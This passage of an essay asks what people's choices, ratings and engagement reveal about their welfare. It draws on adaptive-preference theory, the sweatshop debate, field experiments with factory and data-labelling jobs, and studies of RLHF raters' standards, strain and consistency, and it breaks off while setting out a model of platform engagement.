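Von Weizsäcker (2014), in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, summarises the result that welcome steps never lead in a circle if, and only if, preferences are adaptive. Without numbers for satisfaction, this result needs further assumptions. Suppose that once the tenant was used to the dry flat across town, she ranked the damp flat first, the dry flat second and the nearby flat last. Her preferences would still fit his definition of adaptive preferences, but she could go round in a circle for ever. He rules out such cases for baskets of goods by assuming that small changes in a basket or in someone's tastes don't suddenly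 reverse a ranking, that people prefer more to less, and that different tastes are related in a regular way.

This is an advance on the view that changing preferences make comparison impossible, but a consistent ranking may still be a poor guide to welfare. To connect the two, von Weizsäcker assumes that people prefer a series of steps, each of which they welcome, to staying where they are, even if they know their preferences will change along the way. In *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, Vanberg finds this assumption plausible for someone learning to enjoy the piano but much less so for drinking or smoking. Before their first cigarette, a person may wish never to become a heavy smoker, yet still welcome each extra cigarette.

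Vanberg also worries that an official could use the ranking to justify coercion. If the dry flat is "truly" better for the tenant, the official could argue for moving her there at once. This would be an awkward result for von Weizsäcker, who wants to protect people's freedom to choose. His argument better supports offering the tenant the flat nearby and letting her decide again later. To rely on the ranking, an official would also need to know how she would feel in homes she has never lived in, which neither her present choices nor her satisfaction score can show.

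### The missing account in recommender systems

Designers of recommender systems need an account of how choice relates to welfare if they want to say that recommending what people prefer is good for them. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) argues that research in the field has no coherent account of this. Researchers commonly describe these systems as estimating users' preferences and then recommending good items, which justifies the systems by their effects on welfare and treats preference satisfaction as the measure of welfare. According to Khosrowi and Beck, most of this research lacks an explicit theory of which preferences matter for welfare, and relies on economic theories that decades of work in behavioural science and philosophy have undermined. They also doubt that the systems have genuine information about the preferences that matter for welfare.

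The usual ways of testing recommender systems support this criticism. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) reports that researchers mostly use measures such as click-through rates and treat users' behaviour as the true record of their satisfaction. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025) criticises the field for also assuming that preferences are stable and that the steps between ratings are equal. Assuming that preferences are stable is particularly risky if people grow attached to whatever they are used to.

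Predicting a user's choices more accurately would not make them evidence of her welfare. Suppose a user clicks on 90% of the gossip videos she sees, whether or not they are good for her. A system that always predicts a click will be right nine times out of ten. But she is equally likely to click either way, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9, or 1, and her clicks are no evidence that the videos are good for her.

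Khosrowi and Beck's criticism applies to the claim that recommendations are good for users because they match users' preferences. A company could avoid the criticism by saying only that it predicts what people will click on. To keep the original claim, it would have to do more than record clicks. On the evidential view, it would have to show that users judge their own interests well when they click. On Fumagalli's theory, it would have to find out what users would prefer with better information, and on von Weizsäcker's, how their preferences change as they get used to what it recommends.

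## What data workers' acceptance of the work shows about their own welfare

People who defend low-paid data work can infer from workers' choice to do it that it is good for them, just as designers of recommender systems infer that what users choose is good for them. In a report by the news agency AFP (2025), Scale AI says it warns workers before they deal with disturbing topics and that they can stop a task whenever they choose. A defender of the industry could go further and argue as follows.

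1. The worker chose the job over the other options she knew about.
2. So she prefers it to those options.
3. What she prefers is better for her.
4. So the job makes her better off.

Suppose a worker's next best job pays $1 an hour and she accepts data work at $2. If the jobs are otherwise alike, she almost certainly gains, since a 40-hour week brings her $80 instead of $40. But she gains only by comparison with the $1 job. If food and rent cost her $100 a week, she is still $20 short. She would have accepted just as readily if they had cost $70 or $300, so her acceptance doesn't show whether the pay covers them. It also doesn't show what the employer could afford. She would take $2 whether an hour of her work is worth $2.10 or $22 to the employer, and she might even have taken $1.10.

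The advertised rate may also overstate what she earns. If she waits an unpaid hour for every hour of paid work, she makes $1 an hour and gains nothing. In a survey of US data workers by the American trade union CWA, only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. They reported a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Union surveys may attract workers with complaints, but wherever unpaid waiting occurs, it is a reason to doubt the first premise, because a worker who knows only the hourly rate may be wrong about which job pays better.

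### The sweatshop debate

Philosophers and economists have long argued about the same inference for sweatshops, factories with low pay and poor conditions. *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation* (Zwolinski 2007) defends a careful version of it. If someone chooses a sweatshop job from a very limited set of options, her choice is strong evidence that she considers it the best of them, and so that taking it away would harm her. Her choice may also deserve respect as an exercise of her autonomy, whatever its effect on her welfare. Zwolinski concludes that, other things being equal, it is wrong to take the option away, whether through a ban, a boycott or rules that make the job too expensive to offer.

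Zwolinski compares two kidnappers who ask their prisoner which of two meals she would like. One brings her the meal she chose, and the other brings her the one she didn't. She isn't free in either case, but the second kidnapper wrongs her further by ignoring what she told him. So a choice can be good evidence of a preference even under terrible conditions. But her choice of dinner doesn't show that she is doing well, and Zwolinski doesn't claim that it does. His conclusion is only about taking jobs away, and he leaves open whether the employers are treating their workers wrongly.

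Critics reply that workers may not know what they are agreeing to. They may not foresee an abusive manager, for example, or may underestimate the danger of toxic chemicals. Zwolinski answers that we should then inform them rather than close the factory. This is reasonable policy advice, but it implies that an uninformed worker's choice is weak evidence of what is good for her.

Factories can also take away workers' other options by putting local firms out of business or suppressing unions. Zwolinski cites a 2000 government report from El Salvador that found 229 export factories with about 85,000 workers and no union with a collective contract. A worker may prefer the factory to her remaining options and still have been better off before it came. Zwolinski grants that his argument fails as stated if factories weaken unions throughout the economy, but adds that someone applying for a job today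 can choose only among today's options. This is true and gives her a good reason to take the job, but it doesn't show that the industry has been good for her.

Another objection is that workers can gain from a job and still get too little. Zwolinski describes a case where the master of a tugboat demanded £1,000 to throw a rope to a ship in distress. The ship's master agreed, then sued and got £800 back. Even at £1,000, the rescue was better for the ship's owner than no rescue, but the court found the price unjust. Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, argues that a job can likewise be wrongfully exploitative even if the worker consents and benefits, and that it can still make sense for outsiders not to prevent it. Zwolinski doubts that an employer who helps a worker a little is worse than one who does nothing for her. Both can agree that the worker gains, so they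 disagree about fairness rather than her welfare.

The third premise is that what she prefers is better for her. This can fail when she chooses for other people's sake, as the woman who eats last does. Zwolinski notes that many people take such jobs to help their families survive or to send their children to school. In those cases, much of the benefit may go to the children.

### Scarcity, coercion and adaptation

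Some critics say that poverty coerces people into sweatshops. Zwolinski replies that poverty is bad because it leaves people with few options, and that removing the best one makes their situation worse. A shortage of options, coercion by an employer, and adaptation affect the inference from acceptance to welfare differently, so it helps to keep them separate.

A data worker who merely has few options is like the quarry worker who would leave for a safer job. Her choice of the $2 job over the $1 job is good evidence that it is better for her, but not that she is doing well.

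Coercion changes the options themselves. Suppose that after a month she hears of a job at $3 an hour, but her employer still owes her $200 and will pay it only if she stays another month. For 160 hours of work, she would earn $480 at the new job. If she stays, she gets $320 in wages plus the $200, or $520. She stays to recover her own money, so her choice doesn't show that the $2 job is better for her than the $3 job. If the employer had paid on time, she could have moved and had $680. Threats and debts can have the same effect, since a person may stay in a job only to avoid a penalty her employer created.

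If her standards have adapted, the comparison becomes unreliable. She may have come to believe that people like her earn $2, and so never look at advertisements for jobs at $3. Then we can't infer that the $2 job is the best she could get. Or she may call the pay fair only because of scale adaptation, and still take $3 at once if offered it. Moving from $1 to $2 is still a gain, because the extra dollar buys food whether or not her standards have adapted.

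### How much more employers could pay

Employers can keep pay low if workers stay after a pay cut. Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, measured this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where employers post short tasks that anyone registered can accept. Some of these tasks take less than a minute and pay as little as one cent, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Workers can easily switch employers, so we might expect them to leave those who pay badly.

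Workers on an online task site mostly don't leave when an employer cuts pay. Dube and colleagues analysed a large set of task listings from the site, along with five experiments in which researchers had varied pay at random. Both methods gave an elasticity of labour supply of around 0.1, which means that an employer who cuts pay by 10% loses only about 1% of the labour.

In the standard textbook model, an employer who faces an elasticity of ε and sets one wage for everyone makes the most profit by paying

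wage = value of the work × ε/(1 + ε).

With ε at 0.1, the fraction is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. An employer who gains $22 from an hour's work would therefore profit most by paying $2 for it. Real employers may not set pay this low, and an estimate from one website may not hold for an outsourcing office in Nairobi. But the estimate is a good reason not to assume that competition has already raised pay to what the work is worth.

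The same estimate suggests that people's willingness to do the work is poor evidence of how good the job is. If the elasticity stayed at 0.1 for larger cuts, halving pay from $2 to $1 would reduce the labour supplied by only about 7%. People would do almost as much work at $1 as at $2, so we learn little about the wage from seeing them do it.

### Factory jobs in Ethiopia

Zwolinski treats people queuing for work at the gates of a Nicaraguan free-trade zone as some evidence that they find sweatshop jobs more desirable than the alternatives. In a later post, *Answering the Left-Libertarian Critique of Sweatshops*, he again cites workers' eagerness to accept such jobs. Christopher Blattman and Stefan Dercon saw similar queues in Ethiopia and assumed that the jobs were scarce and widely desired, but they then ran an experiment that casts doubt on this.

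*Occupational Choice in Early Industrializing Societies* (Blattman and Dercon, 2016) describes an experiment with five firms that were each hiring dozens of people at once: a bottling plant, a vegetable farm, a flower farm, a shoe manufacturer and a garment factory. The 947 participants had applied for the jobs and passed the firms' screening. Most were unemployed women in their early twenties. The researchers randomly assigned 304 participants to receive a job offer and 285 to receive $300 and some business training. The other 358 received neither.

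One in ten people offered a job never turned up, and another fifth quit within a month. By the end of the year 77% had left, very few of them because they were dismissed. Many quit without another job to go to. They described the work as hard, badly paid and hazardous.

After a year, people who had been offered a job earned no more on average than those who had received nothing, though the estimate is imprecise. About 7.3% of those offered a job reported serious difficulty with everyday activities such as walking or carrying water, compared with 4% of the others. These figures are based on a small number of self-reported cases. There was also weak evidence that the job offers made people slightly more satisfied with their lives, so a researcher who asked only about satisfaction might have missed the harm to their health.

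The applicants may still have chosen well. In interviews, many said they had used the factory to get through a spell without work. They also seem to have had some idea of the risks, since applicants who were offered a job did not come to see factories as clearly more dangerous than the other applicants did. A bad job can be better than six weeks without work, but no better than whatever turns up in the seventh week. Acceptance is evidence of how the options looked on the day, and we need to know whether people stay, and why, before we draw conclusions about the rest of the year.

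The grants show how much the applicants' choices depended on their lack of money. At the end of the year, 9% of those who had received $300 were in industrial work, compared with 20% of those who had received nothing, and the recipients earned about a third more. Many people who apply for factory jobs would apparently rather run a small business if they could afford to start one.

*Impacts of industrial and entrepreneurial jobs on youth* (Blattman, Dercon and Franklin, 2020) found no remaining effects on income or health after five years, by which time only one in six participants was still in factory work. Early income results were better in another Ethiopian trial, which gave randomly chosen young women help with applying for work in a new industrial park. *Short-Run Welfare Impacts of Factory Jobs* (Tefera, Buehren and Goldstein, 2020) reports that this help raised monthly income by nearly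 30%, but also worsened health and lowered the women's opinion of factory work. *Do Factory Jobs Improve Welfare?* (Abebe, Buehren and Goldstein, 2025), which followed 687 job seekers, found that the effects on income and employment had largely disappeared four years later.

### Data work at Sama

A similar experiment with data work in Nairobi had much better results. Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021), in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, worked with Sama, a company that tags images and prepares other training data for clients such as Google. The 1,115 participants had applied for Sama's free ten-day course and passed an online screening. Sama recruits English-speaking high school graduates aged 18 to 35 from low-income settlements for the course. The researchers randomly assigned 548 people to the course with a referral for a job at Sama, 286 to the course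 alone, and 281 to neither.

About half of those with a referral ended up working at Sama. After two and a half years on average, the whole referral group earned 37% more than the group that received neither the course nor a referral. The gain was 60% for women and 26% for men. The referral group's unemployment rate was also ten percentage points lower, and its members rated their lives half a point higher on a scale from 0 to 10. The course alone had little effect on earnings, so the earnings gains came mainly from the jobs.

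This is good evidence that these jobs made people better off than they would otherwise have been. It is also a real case of a large gain at a low wage. Sama paid an average of $301 a month including benefits, which is about two and a half times Kenya's formal minimum wage, or about $1.50 an hour for 22 nine-hour shifts a month. Part of the gain came from having more work, since the referral group worked 22% more hours. Before the programme, people in the comparison group rated their lives at 4.3 on average, so a gain of half a rung would still have left them below the middle of the ladder.

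Expectations can affect what work people accept. After 16 months, the people who received only the course were doing slightly worse than those who had received no training. Atkin and colleagues think the course raised their hopes of a technical job without giving them a way to get one, so some of them held out for one. Later, the men in particular took other kinds of work, and their earnings recovered. A man who turned down shop work in the first year and accepted it in the third did not necessarily come to like it more. He may only have lowered his expectations, which in this case probably raised his income.

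Sama's employees worked in an office and had health care and a pension, so the results may not hold for freelancers or for people who review violent material. Their jobs were still insecure. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 workers in Kenya lost their jobs after Meta ended its contract with Sama in 2026.

### What data workers say about their jobs

Survey results from data workers vary widely with who runs the survey and who answers it. Research teams that survey their own annotators tend to get favourable answers. For *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of AI models that judge other models' outputs, 11 annotators filled in a voluntary questionnaire. All were glad they had done the work, and 73% agreed that the pay was fair, with the rest neutral. *CrossNews-UA* (2025) describes a project that based its pay on Ukraine's minimum wage, then $1.12 an hour. Annotators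 who used the platform's rating tool gave the project 4.98 out of 5 for the fairness of its pay, its task design and the organisers' responsiveness.

These ratings may be sincere. People who rate a project probably compare it with other projects on the same platform, so they can reasonably call it fair without thinking that $1.12 an hour is enough to live on. Such surveys also miss people who turned the work down, and may miss those who gave up early. In Ethiopia, a survey of the workers still at the factories after a year would have left out more than three quarters of those offered a job.

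Workers' organisations tend to reach people with more to complain about. WageIndicator, which collects data on wages, ran its survey with Kenya's Data Labelers Association during the layoffs at Sama and received 57 voluntary, anonymous responses. Six in ten respondents found the work mentally exhausting, and nine in ten were worried about their future. The layoffs probably raised both figures.

The answers about pay probably depend less on mood. Of those who replied, 94% of the women and 72% of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. But only two in ten men, and none of the women, earned what WageIndicator calculates a data worker needs to cover living expenses and the costs of the work, such as internet access. Most were like the woman who earns $80 a week and needs $100.

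In *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya online and found low pay and a lack of compensation for exposure to graphic content. If workers freely accepted this material in exchange for money, we would expect the jobs that involve it to pay more. Wilson and colleagues also cite earlier studies that found high levels of stress and trauma symptoms among content moderators. If such harm builds up over months, a worker who has never experienced it can hardly take it into account when she accepts the job.

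When data workers fear for their jobs, a lack of complaints is weak evidence that they are content. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which documents a set of human ratings for training AI models, lists Scale AI's support teams and a hotline for anonymous reports as ways for workers to get help or complain. Workers may still hesitate to use them. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies, cites media reports that GlobalLogic, a contractor that helps improve Google's Gemini models, fired workers in the US after they raised concerns about pay and conditions.

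Joan Kinyua, the president of the Data Labelers Association and a former data labeller, told WageIndicator that younger workers are usually comfortable with low pay because they don't know how much they should be earning. This sounds more like a lack of information than an adaptive preference, and telling them what others earn might change their minds. She said of her own low pay that "at least I was earning something", which suggests that she had few options and knew it.

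Edwin Mwaura has labelled data in Kenya for eight years, but his staying may not be stronger evidence that the work suits him than his accepting it was. According to WageIndicator, his skills don't transfer to any other field, so his only options now are other jobs in data labelling and AI. He may have had better alternatives when he started.

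## What data workers' ratings show about the welfare of others

Data workers mostly rate answers meant for other people, so their ratings could be good evidence of what helps users even if the job does little for the workers themselves. But a worker's circumstances may affect her judgement. For example, a woman who has never been able to see a doctor might rate a chatbot's mediocre advice about a child's fever as good. How much this matters depends on what the developer wants from her, and Coyne distinguishes three roles a rater can have: extension, evidence and authority.

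### Three roles for a rater

In the extension role, a worker tries to answer as the system's designers would. The designers choose workers who agree with them, test those workers on examples the designers have labelled, and overrule them when they disagree. Coyne counts InstructGPT as an example, because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. The researchers also tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

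If the designers would have called the fever advice mediocre, the woman has made a mistake, and comparing her rating with their labels can reveal it. But even if her ratings match theirs perfectly, they show only what the designers think is good for users. Designers who have always had a doctor may not notice that "see your doctor" is useless advice to a mother who can't see one.

When the worker's judgement serves as evidence, it gives the designers a reason to change their minds. For a factual question, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, they should look for raters with relevant knowledge, so the woman's lack of medical experience counts against her. But it can also count in her favour. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a particular social position may recognise harms that outsiders miss. Even if she may be a poor judge of the dose, she may judge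 well whether a family without a clinic could follow the advice.

Sometimes the designers want evidence of what a community thinks. A survey of which medical answers people find acceptable should include people with low standards, so the woman's standard is part of what the survey is meant to measure. Her rating can be accurate evidence of people's preferences, but those preferences may be a poor guide to their welfare.

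In the authority role, ratings count because of who the raters are, much as votes do. Coyne thinks a lone worker has no such authority. A group might have it if it were a random or representative sample of the public and the company agreed to follow its decisions. Being poor is no reason to discount anyone's vote, but a workforce that companies recruit mainly where wages are low is not a representative sample of users. Votes are also not primarily evidence of welfare, and a fairly chosen panel can make a legitimate decision that leaves users worse off.

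Developers often don't make clear whose standards workers should apply. Coyne criticises OpenAI's instruction to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", because a worker could not tell whether to apply company policy, the community's standards or her own. Anthropic's researchers deliberately let their early raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. A worker's deprivation is most likely to affect the data when she falls back on her own standards. Coyne recommends collecting ratings separately for different questions, so that a company might decide the chatbot's tone itself but ask people with medical knowledge about doses.

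### A low standard for good service

The closest evidence on low standards comes from surveys about healthcare. In *Population expectations of primary care quality in 18 countries*, Lewis, Sabwa and colleagues (2026) asked 18,312 people to rate the same two descriptions of a doctor's visit, one poor and one adequate. Since everyone judged the same visits, differences in the ratings came from the raters. About 16% rated the poor visit as fair or better, and people with higher incomes and more education were less likely to do so.

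We would expect this if deprivation lowers standards, but the differences between countries are less simple. The share was lowest in the UK (6%) and highest in South Korea (41%), ahead of India (31%). An employer therefore can't infer a worker's standard from her country's wealth.

Roder-DeWan, Gage and colleagues (2019), in *Expectations of healthcare quality*, surveyed 17,996 internet users in 12 low- and middle-income countries. Respondents read about a nurse who courteously changes a patient's blood pressure medicine without measuring his blood pressure or asking about his symptoms. Just over half (53%) rated this care as good or better. The odds of doing so were 2.2 times as high for people with no formal schooling as for university graduates, after adjusting for other differences. There was no clear pattern by national income.

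The two surveys differ widely on how common low standards are. Only about 8% of Lewis and colleagues' respondents rated the poor visit as good or better, although seven countries appear in both surveys. The surveys used different descriptions and found respondents in different ways, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how many data workers would accept poor medical advice.

The ratings also don't show that people's preferences have adapted. Roder-DeWan and colleagues suggest that some people are resigned to poor care and that others don't know what good care involves. Telling the second group what a nurse should check might be enough to change some of their ratings.

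A worker's low standard matters less when she compares answers than when she grades them, because marking every answer more generously doesn't change how she ranks them. Her ranking changes only if her experience affects what she looks for. For example, she may have learned to value courtesy because it was the only part of a consultation she could judge.

Random carelessness has a milder effect than a shared standard of this kind. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a careless rater as someone equally likely to pick either answer. In a made-up example, raters choose between a thorough answer and a polite but careless one. Those used to good medical care choose the thorough answer 80% of the time, while those who have learned to judge by courtesy choose it 40% of the time.

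| Who does the rating | Share choosing the thorough answer | Its lead in the reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Only raters used to good care | 80% | 1.39 |
| Half used to good care, half choosing at random | 65% | 0.62 |
| One fifth used to good care, four fifths going by courtesy | 48% | −0.08 |

Careless raters who choose at random shrink the thorough answer's lead but can't reverse it, however many the company hires. If a standard shared by the raters reverses the lead, as it can, collecting more ratings from the same workforce would only make the wrong result look more certain.

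### Deference to whoever pays

A worker who needs the money has good reason to give the ratings she thinks her employer wants, especially if the employer drops people who disagree. This is no problem in the extension role, where her job is to guess the employer's view, but in the evidence role it leads the company to mistake its own opinion for independent support. Coyne sees a small case of this at Anthropic, whose researchers wanted raters' independent judgement but also discussed hard cases with them in a chat channel.

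Employers can influence ratings without threatening anyone. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* with a simple delivery game. A vehicle lost a point for each move, gained a point for each coin, and gained 50 points for reaching its destination. The researchers taught everyone these rules and then asked which of two short stretches of driving they preferred. People could compare the points each vehicle had earned so far, or how far each fell short of the best possible driving. The vehicle with more points may be the one that fell further short, for example because it stopped to collect a coin.

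In one experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to see the points earned, the shortfall, or neither. People's preferences moved towards whichever measure they saw, although the researchers did not tell them to use it. Training people to use one of the measures also moved their preferences towards it. When people trained on one game rated another, the training carried over for points earned but not for the shortfall, perhaps because the shortfall was tiring to work out. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects only in some cases.

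The scoring rules were the same for everyone, so the shifts came from how people applied them. Real rating tasks have no such rules, so an employer's examples and corrections can probably affect the results more. The experiment doesn't show whether poor workers are easier to influence than rich ones.

Workers may also defer to the AI system whose output they are checking. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected labels that an AI system had attached to tables of emissions data. Those who viewed AI more favourably left more of its errors uncorrected. But they differed from the others in how much they trusted AI, and someone at any income can trust it too much.

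### Strain and fatigue

Tired or distressed workers may reward different answers than rested workers do. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that workers under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and postpone practical advice. The paper describes how this could affect a model and how to look for it.

Let p₀ be the probability that an unstrained worker picks the comforting answer, f the share of ratings that workers make under strain, and δ the amount by which strain raises the probability. The probability across all ratings is then

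p = p₀ + fδ.

If p₀ is 0.50, f is 0.20 and δ is 0.15, then p is 0.53. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model then scores the comforting answer about 0.12 higher than the other one. Training the language model can magnify this small difference. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds that the model gives the comforting answer rather than the other one by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. If λ were 0.1, the odds would more than triple.

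Hiring more workers under the same conditions would not remove the shift in ratings, because the new workers would be strained too. Shared conditions also make the shift harder to measure. Suppose a company employs 1,000 workers in groups of 200, and ratings within each group have a correlation of 0.1. According to a standard formula from survey statistics, the 1,000 workers provide only as much information as about 48 independent workers (1,000/(1 + 199 × 0.1)).

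These figures are illustrations, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the idea as a hypothesis. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from people who moderate content or label unsafe material, and there is little direct evidence about people who rank answers. The most direct test would be whether workers choose comforting answers more often as their exposure to distressing material builds up. Only companies hold the records needed for this test, and researchers would also have to rule out changes in the prompts as the cause.

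Strain also differs from deprivation, since a well-paid doctor who rates accounts of abuse all day may be exhausted and a poor worker with an easy task may not be tired.

### Comparing raters by income and country

To find out whether deprivation changes ratings, we would need to compare raters who are alike except in what they lack. The existing comparisons are much less controlled. *Ethics Whitepaper* (2024), a guide to research on language models, lists studies that link people's labels to their education, cultural background, gender and expertise, and others that find differences in quality between recruitment platforms. It also notes that researchers often don't record raters' identities and beliefs.

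None of these comparisons isolates deprivation. Raters with little schooling may be poor, but they may also be less used to the task or read the language less easily. Raters in different countries differ in religion, law and manners as well as income. So if two groups disagree about whether an answer is offensive, we can't conclude that one has learned to put up with more.

A better study would resemble the Ethiopian experiment with cash grants. Researchers could give randomly chosen raters access to a good clinic for a year, and have all the raters rate the same medical answers before and after. If the ratings of raters with access moved closer to experienced doctors' ratings, this would be strong evidence that a lack of care had affected their earlier ratings. It would not show whether the raters had been resigned or merely uninformed, since a year of good care could change either.

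### Absent and unstable opinions

Researchers know more about whether raters have steady opinions than about where those opinions come from. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no real opinion on the question. Political scientists have studied non-attitudes since 1964, when Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. A constructed preference is formed on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so it may change with the wording.

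In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in two public sets of ratings. In the first, PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale. The team found 44 cases in which someone had scored identical replies to the same message at least 15 points apart. It classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

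In the second set, PluriHarms, 100 people had rated how harmful various requests were. The team chose three pairs of requests that asked for the same thing in different words. About 17% of the ratings for these pairs differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version of it. These results show that large inconsistencies occur, but the examples are few, and the researchers themselves decided which requests were equivalent and what caused each inconsistency.

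They then asked whether inconsistency affects a group's overall verdict. For each rater and each theme, such as self-harm, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme / expected variance of a random batch of her ratings.

The more consistent half of the raters scored requests as 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half did. If both halves contributed equally to the overall mean, dropping the less consistent half would raise it by about 6.6 points. The paper's abstract incorrectly gives 13.19 points as the shift from filtering out inconsistent raters.

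For 18.6% of requests, filtering also reversed the majority's verdict on whether the request was harmful. The verdicts came from repeatedly drawn panels of five raters. The detailed results list 17 reversals when panels included only the more consistent raters and 11 when they included only the less consistent ones. Some reversals may therefore have come from drawing small panels from a different pool rather than from removing bad ratings.

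The measure of inconsistency is also open to doubt, because requests within one theme can differ widely in how harmful they are. A rater who gives 20 to a worried question about self-harm and 90 to a request for instructions varies more within the theme than one who gives 90 to both. The measure may therefore count her as inconsistent for distinguishing between more and less harmful requests, which could help explain why the "consistent" raters were stricter.

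Among the 97 PluriHarms raters whose circumstances the team knew, neither income nor education helped much to predict how inconsistent a rater was. This is some evidence against the idea that poorer raters answer more erratically. But they may still accept worse answers, because a rater can be consistently lenient.

### Unnoticed swaps and changes of mind

People may also fail to notice when someone misreports their choice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people recruited online each choose the better of two chatbot answers 20 times. After some choices, a new page showed the chosen answer alone and asked for an explanation. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer and presented it as the chosen one. In 91% of these 200 swaps, the person's explanation did not mention the switch. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning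 star, then praised the rejected answer, which contained factual errors, as "specific and accurate".

The finding is limited evidence against the original choices, because Wu made each swap after the person had chosen, and a person can choose sensibly and then forget which of two unfamiliar texts she picked. Some of the explanations referred to the original answer, and 40% of participants showed some sign of noticing the swap. Still, the result gives developers a reason not to treat written explanations as evidence that a rater had a settled preference.

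Wu also reversed some of the choices in an Anthropic dataset before training reward models on it, to test how well the models reveal bad data. Reversing a tenth of the choices lowered one model's accuracy in predicting people's choices by only 0.9 percentage points. But reversing about 16% of the choices for one model, and about 33% for another of a different size, halved the average gap in score between preferred and rejected answers. A developer who watches only accuracy could therefore miss a serious problem with the ratings. Reversing the closest 30% of comparisons did far more damage than reversing the clearest 30%.

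Inconsistency is not always a fault, however. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the cases throughout the study. Among the 404 people who passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions, answers to a repeated case changed between 6% and 20% of the time on average. Changes were more common in hard cases, where each patient had several points in their favour. Some people gradually based their decisions on fewer factors, while others' answers seemed to vary at random.

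Keswani and colleagues point out that an AI system should follow a change in a rater's choices that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from tiredness. But the choices alone don't show the cause of the change, so a rater who thinks harder about a case and corrects herself will look just as unreliable as one who has stopped paying attention.

### Why consistency checks can pass an adapted preference

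Consistency checks can catch people who have no opinion or whose opinion depends on the wording, but an adapted preference may pass them all. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, a genuine preference tends to stay the same over time and across different wordings, predict what a person does, and fit with her related attitudes. A tenant who has stopped wanting a dry flat may give the same answer next month and when the question is reworded, turn down a dry flat if someone offers it, and think that people make too much fuss about damp.

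Raters can also apply a low standard for other people's care consistently. Suppose one rater has never had a doctor and gives a mediocre medical answer 80 out of 100 each time she sees it. Another has good care and gives it 40 one week and 60 the next, because she is unsure how much its omissions matter. A consistency check that allows a 15-point difference would keep the first rater and drop the second, even if doctors would give the answer 50. A company that removed inconsistent raters like the second could end up with a larger share of raters who had adapted.

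Agreement between raters doesn't solve the problem either, because people who live in similar conditions may adapt in similar ways. The table shows the results we would expect from two common checks.

| What lies behind the rating | Does the rater repeat it? | Do other raters agree? |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | Usually not | Only by chance |
| An opinion formed on the spot | Often not, if the wording changes | Sometimes, if they see the same wording |
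| An unusual reading of "helpful" | Yes | Usually not |
| A standard that has adapted to deprivation | Yes, while her circumstances stay the same | Yes, if they have adapted too |
| An informed judgement | Usually | Usually, if they are also informed |

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for a valid rating. They worry that a rater may consistently apply her own reading of a word such as "helpful", and they suggest interviewing raters to find out what they mean by it. Interviews could also reveal that a rater has a low standard, for example if she says an answer is better than anything she would hear at her local clinic. Interviews are less likely to reveal an adaptation she is unaware of.

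Repeating the test after the rater's options have changed would be a more useful check for adaptation, since adapted preferences tend to change with those options. But her rating might also change because she has learned something, and most companies cannot change their workers' access to doctors anyway. Companies can more easily compare ratings with evidence from outside the workforce. For medical answers, that could be the judgement of doctors or, better, what happens to patients who follow the advice. No such measure is available for an answer meant to console someone after a bereavement, and a stable rating from people who expect little comfort may be hard to tell from a good one.

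## What engagement shows about users' welfare

A user, unlike a data worker, responds on her own behalf, so her behaviour could be more direct evidence of her welfare than a worker's rating. Companies also have far more behavioural data than ratings, because every session leaves a record of what she opened and how long she stayed. But she may stay for a long time because she enjoys it, because she finds it hard to stop, out of habit, or only because her friends are there. She may also have an adaptive preference, if she has stopped wanting to spend her evenings another way because she thinks she can't.

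### How a long session can be worth nothing

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform whose owners care only about their users' welfare but judge it by how long people stay. The paper introduces this mistake with the example of a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest was hoping he would take it away.

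The user in the model sees a stream of items, such as posts or videos. She has an impulsive side, "system 1", and a reflective side, "system 2". Whenever an item appeals to system 1, she goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to leave. Four numbers describe her situation:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2, as long as system 2 is still interested.
- W is the value of what she could have done elsewhere in the time an item takes.
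- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to system 1, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness".

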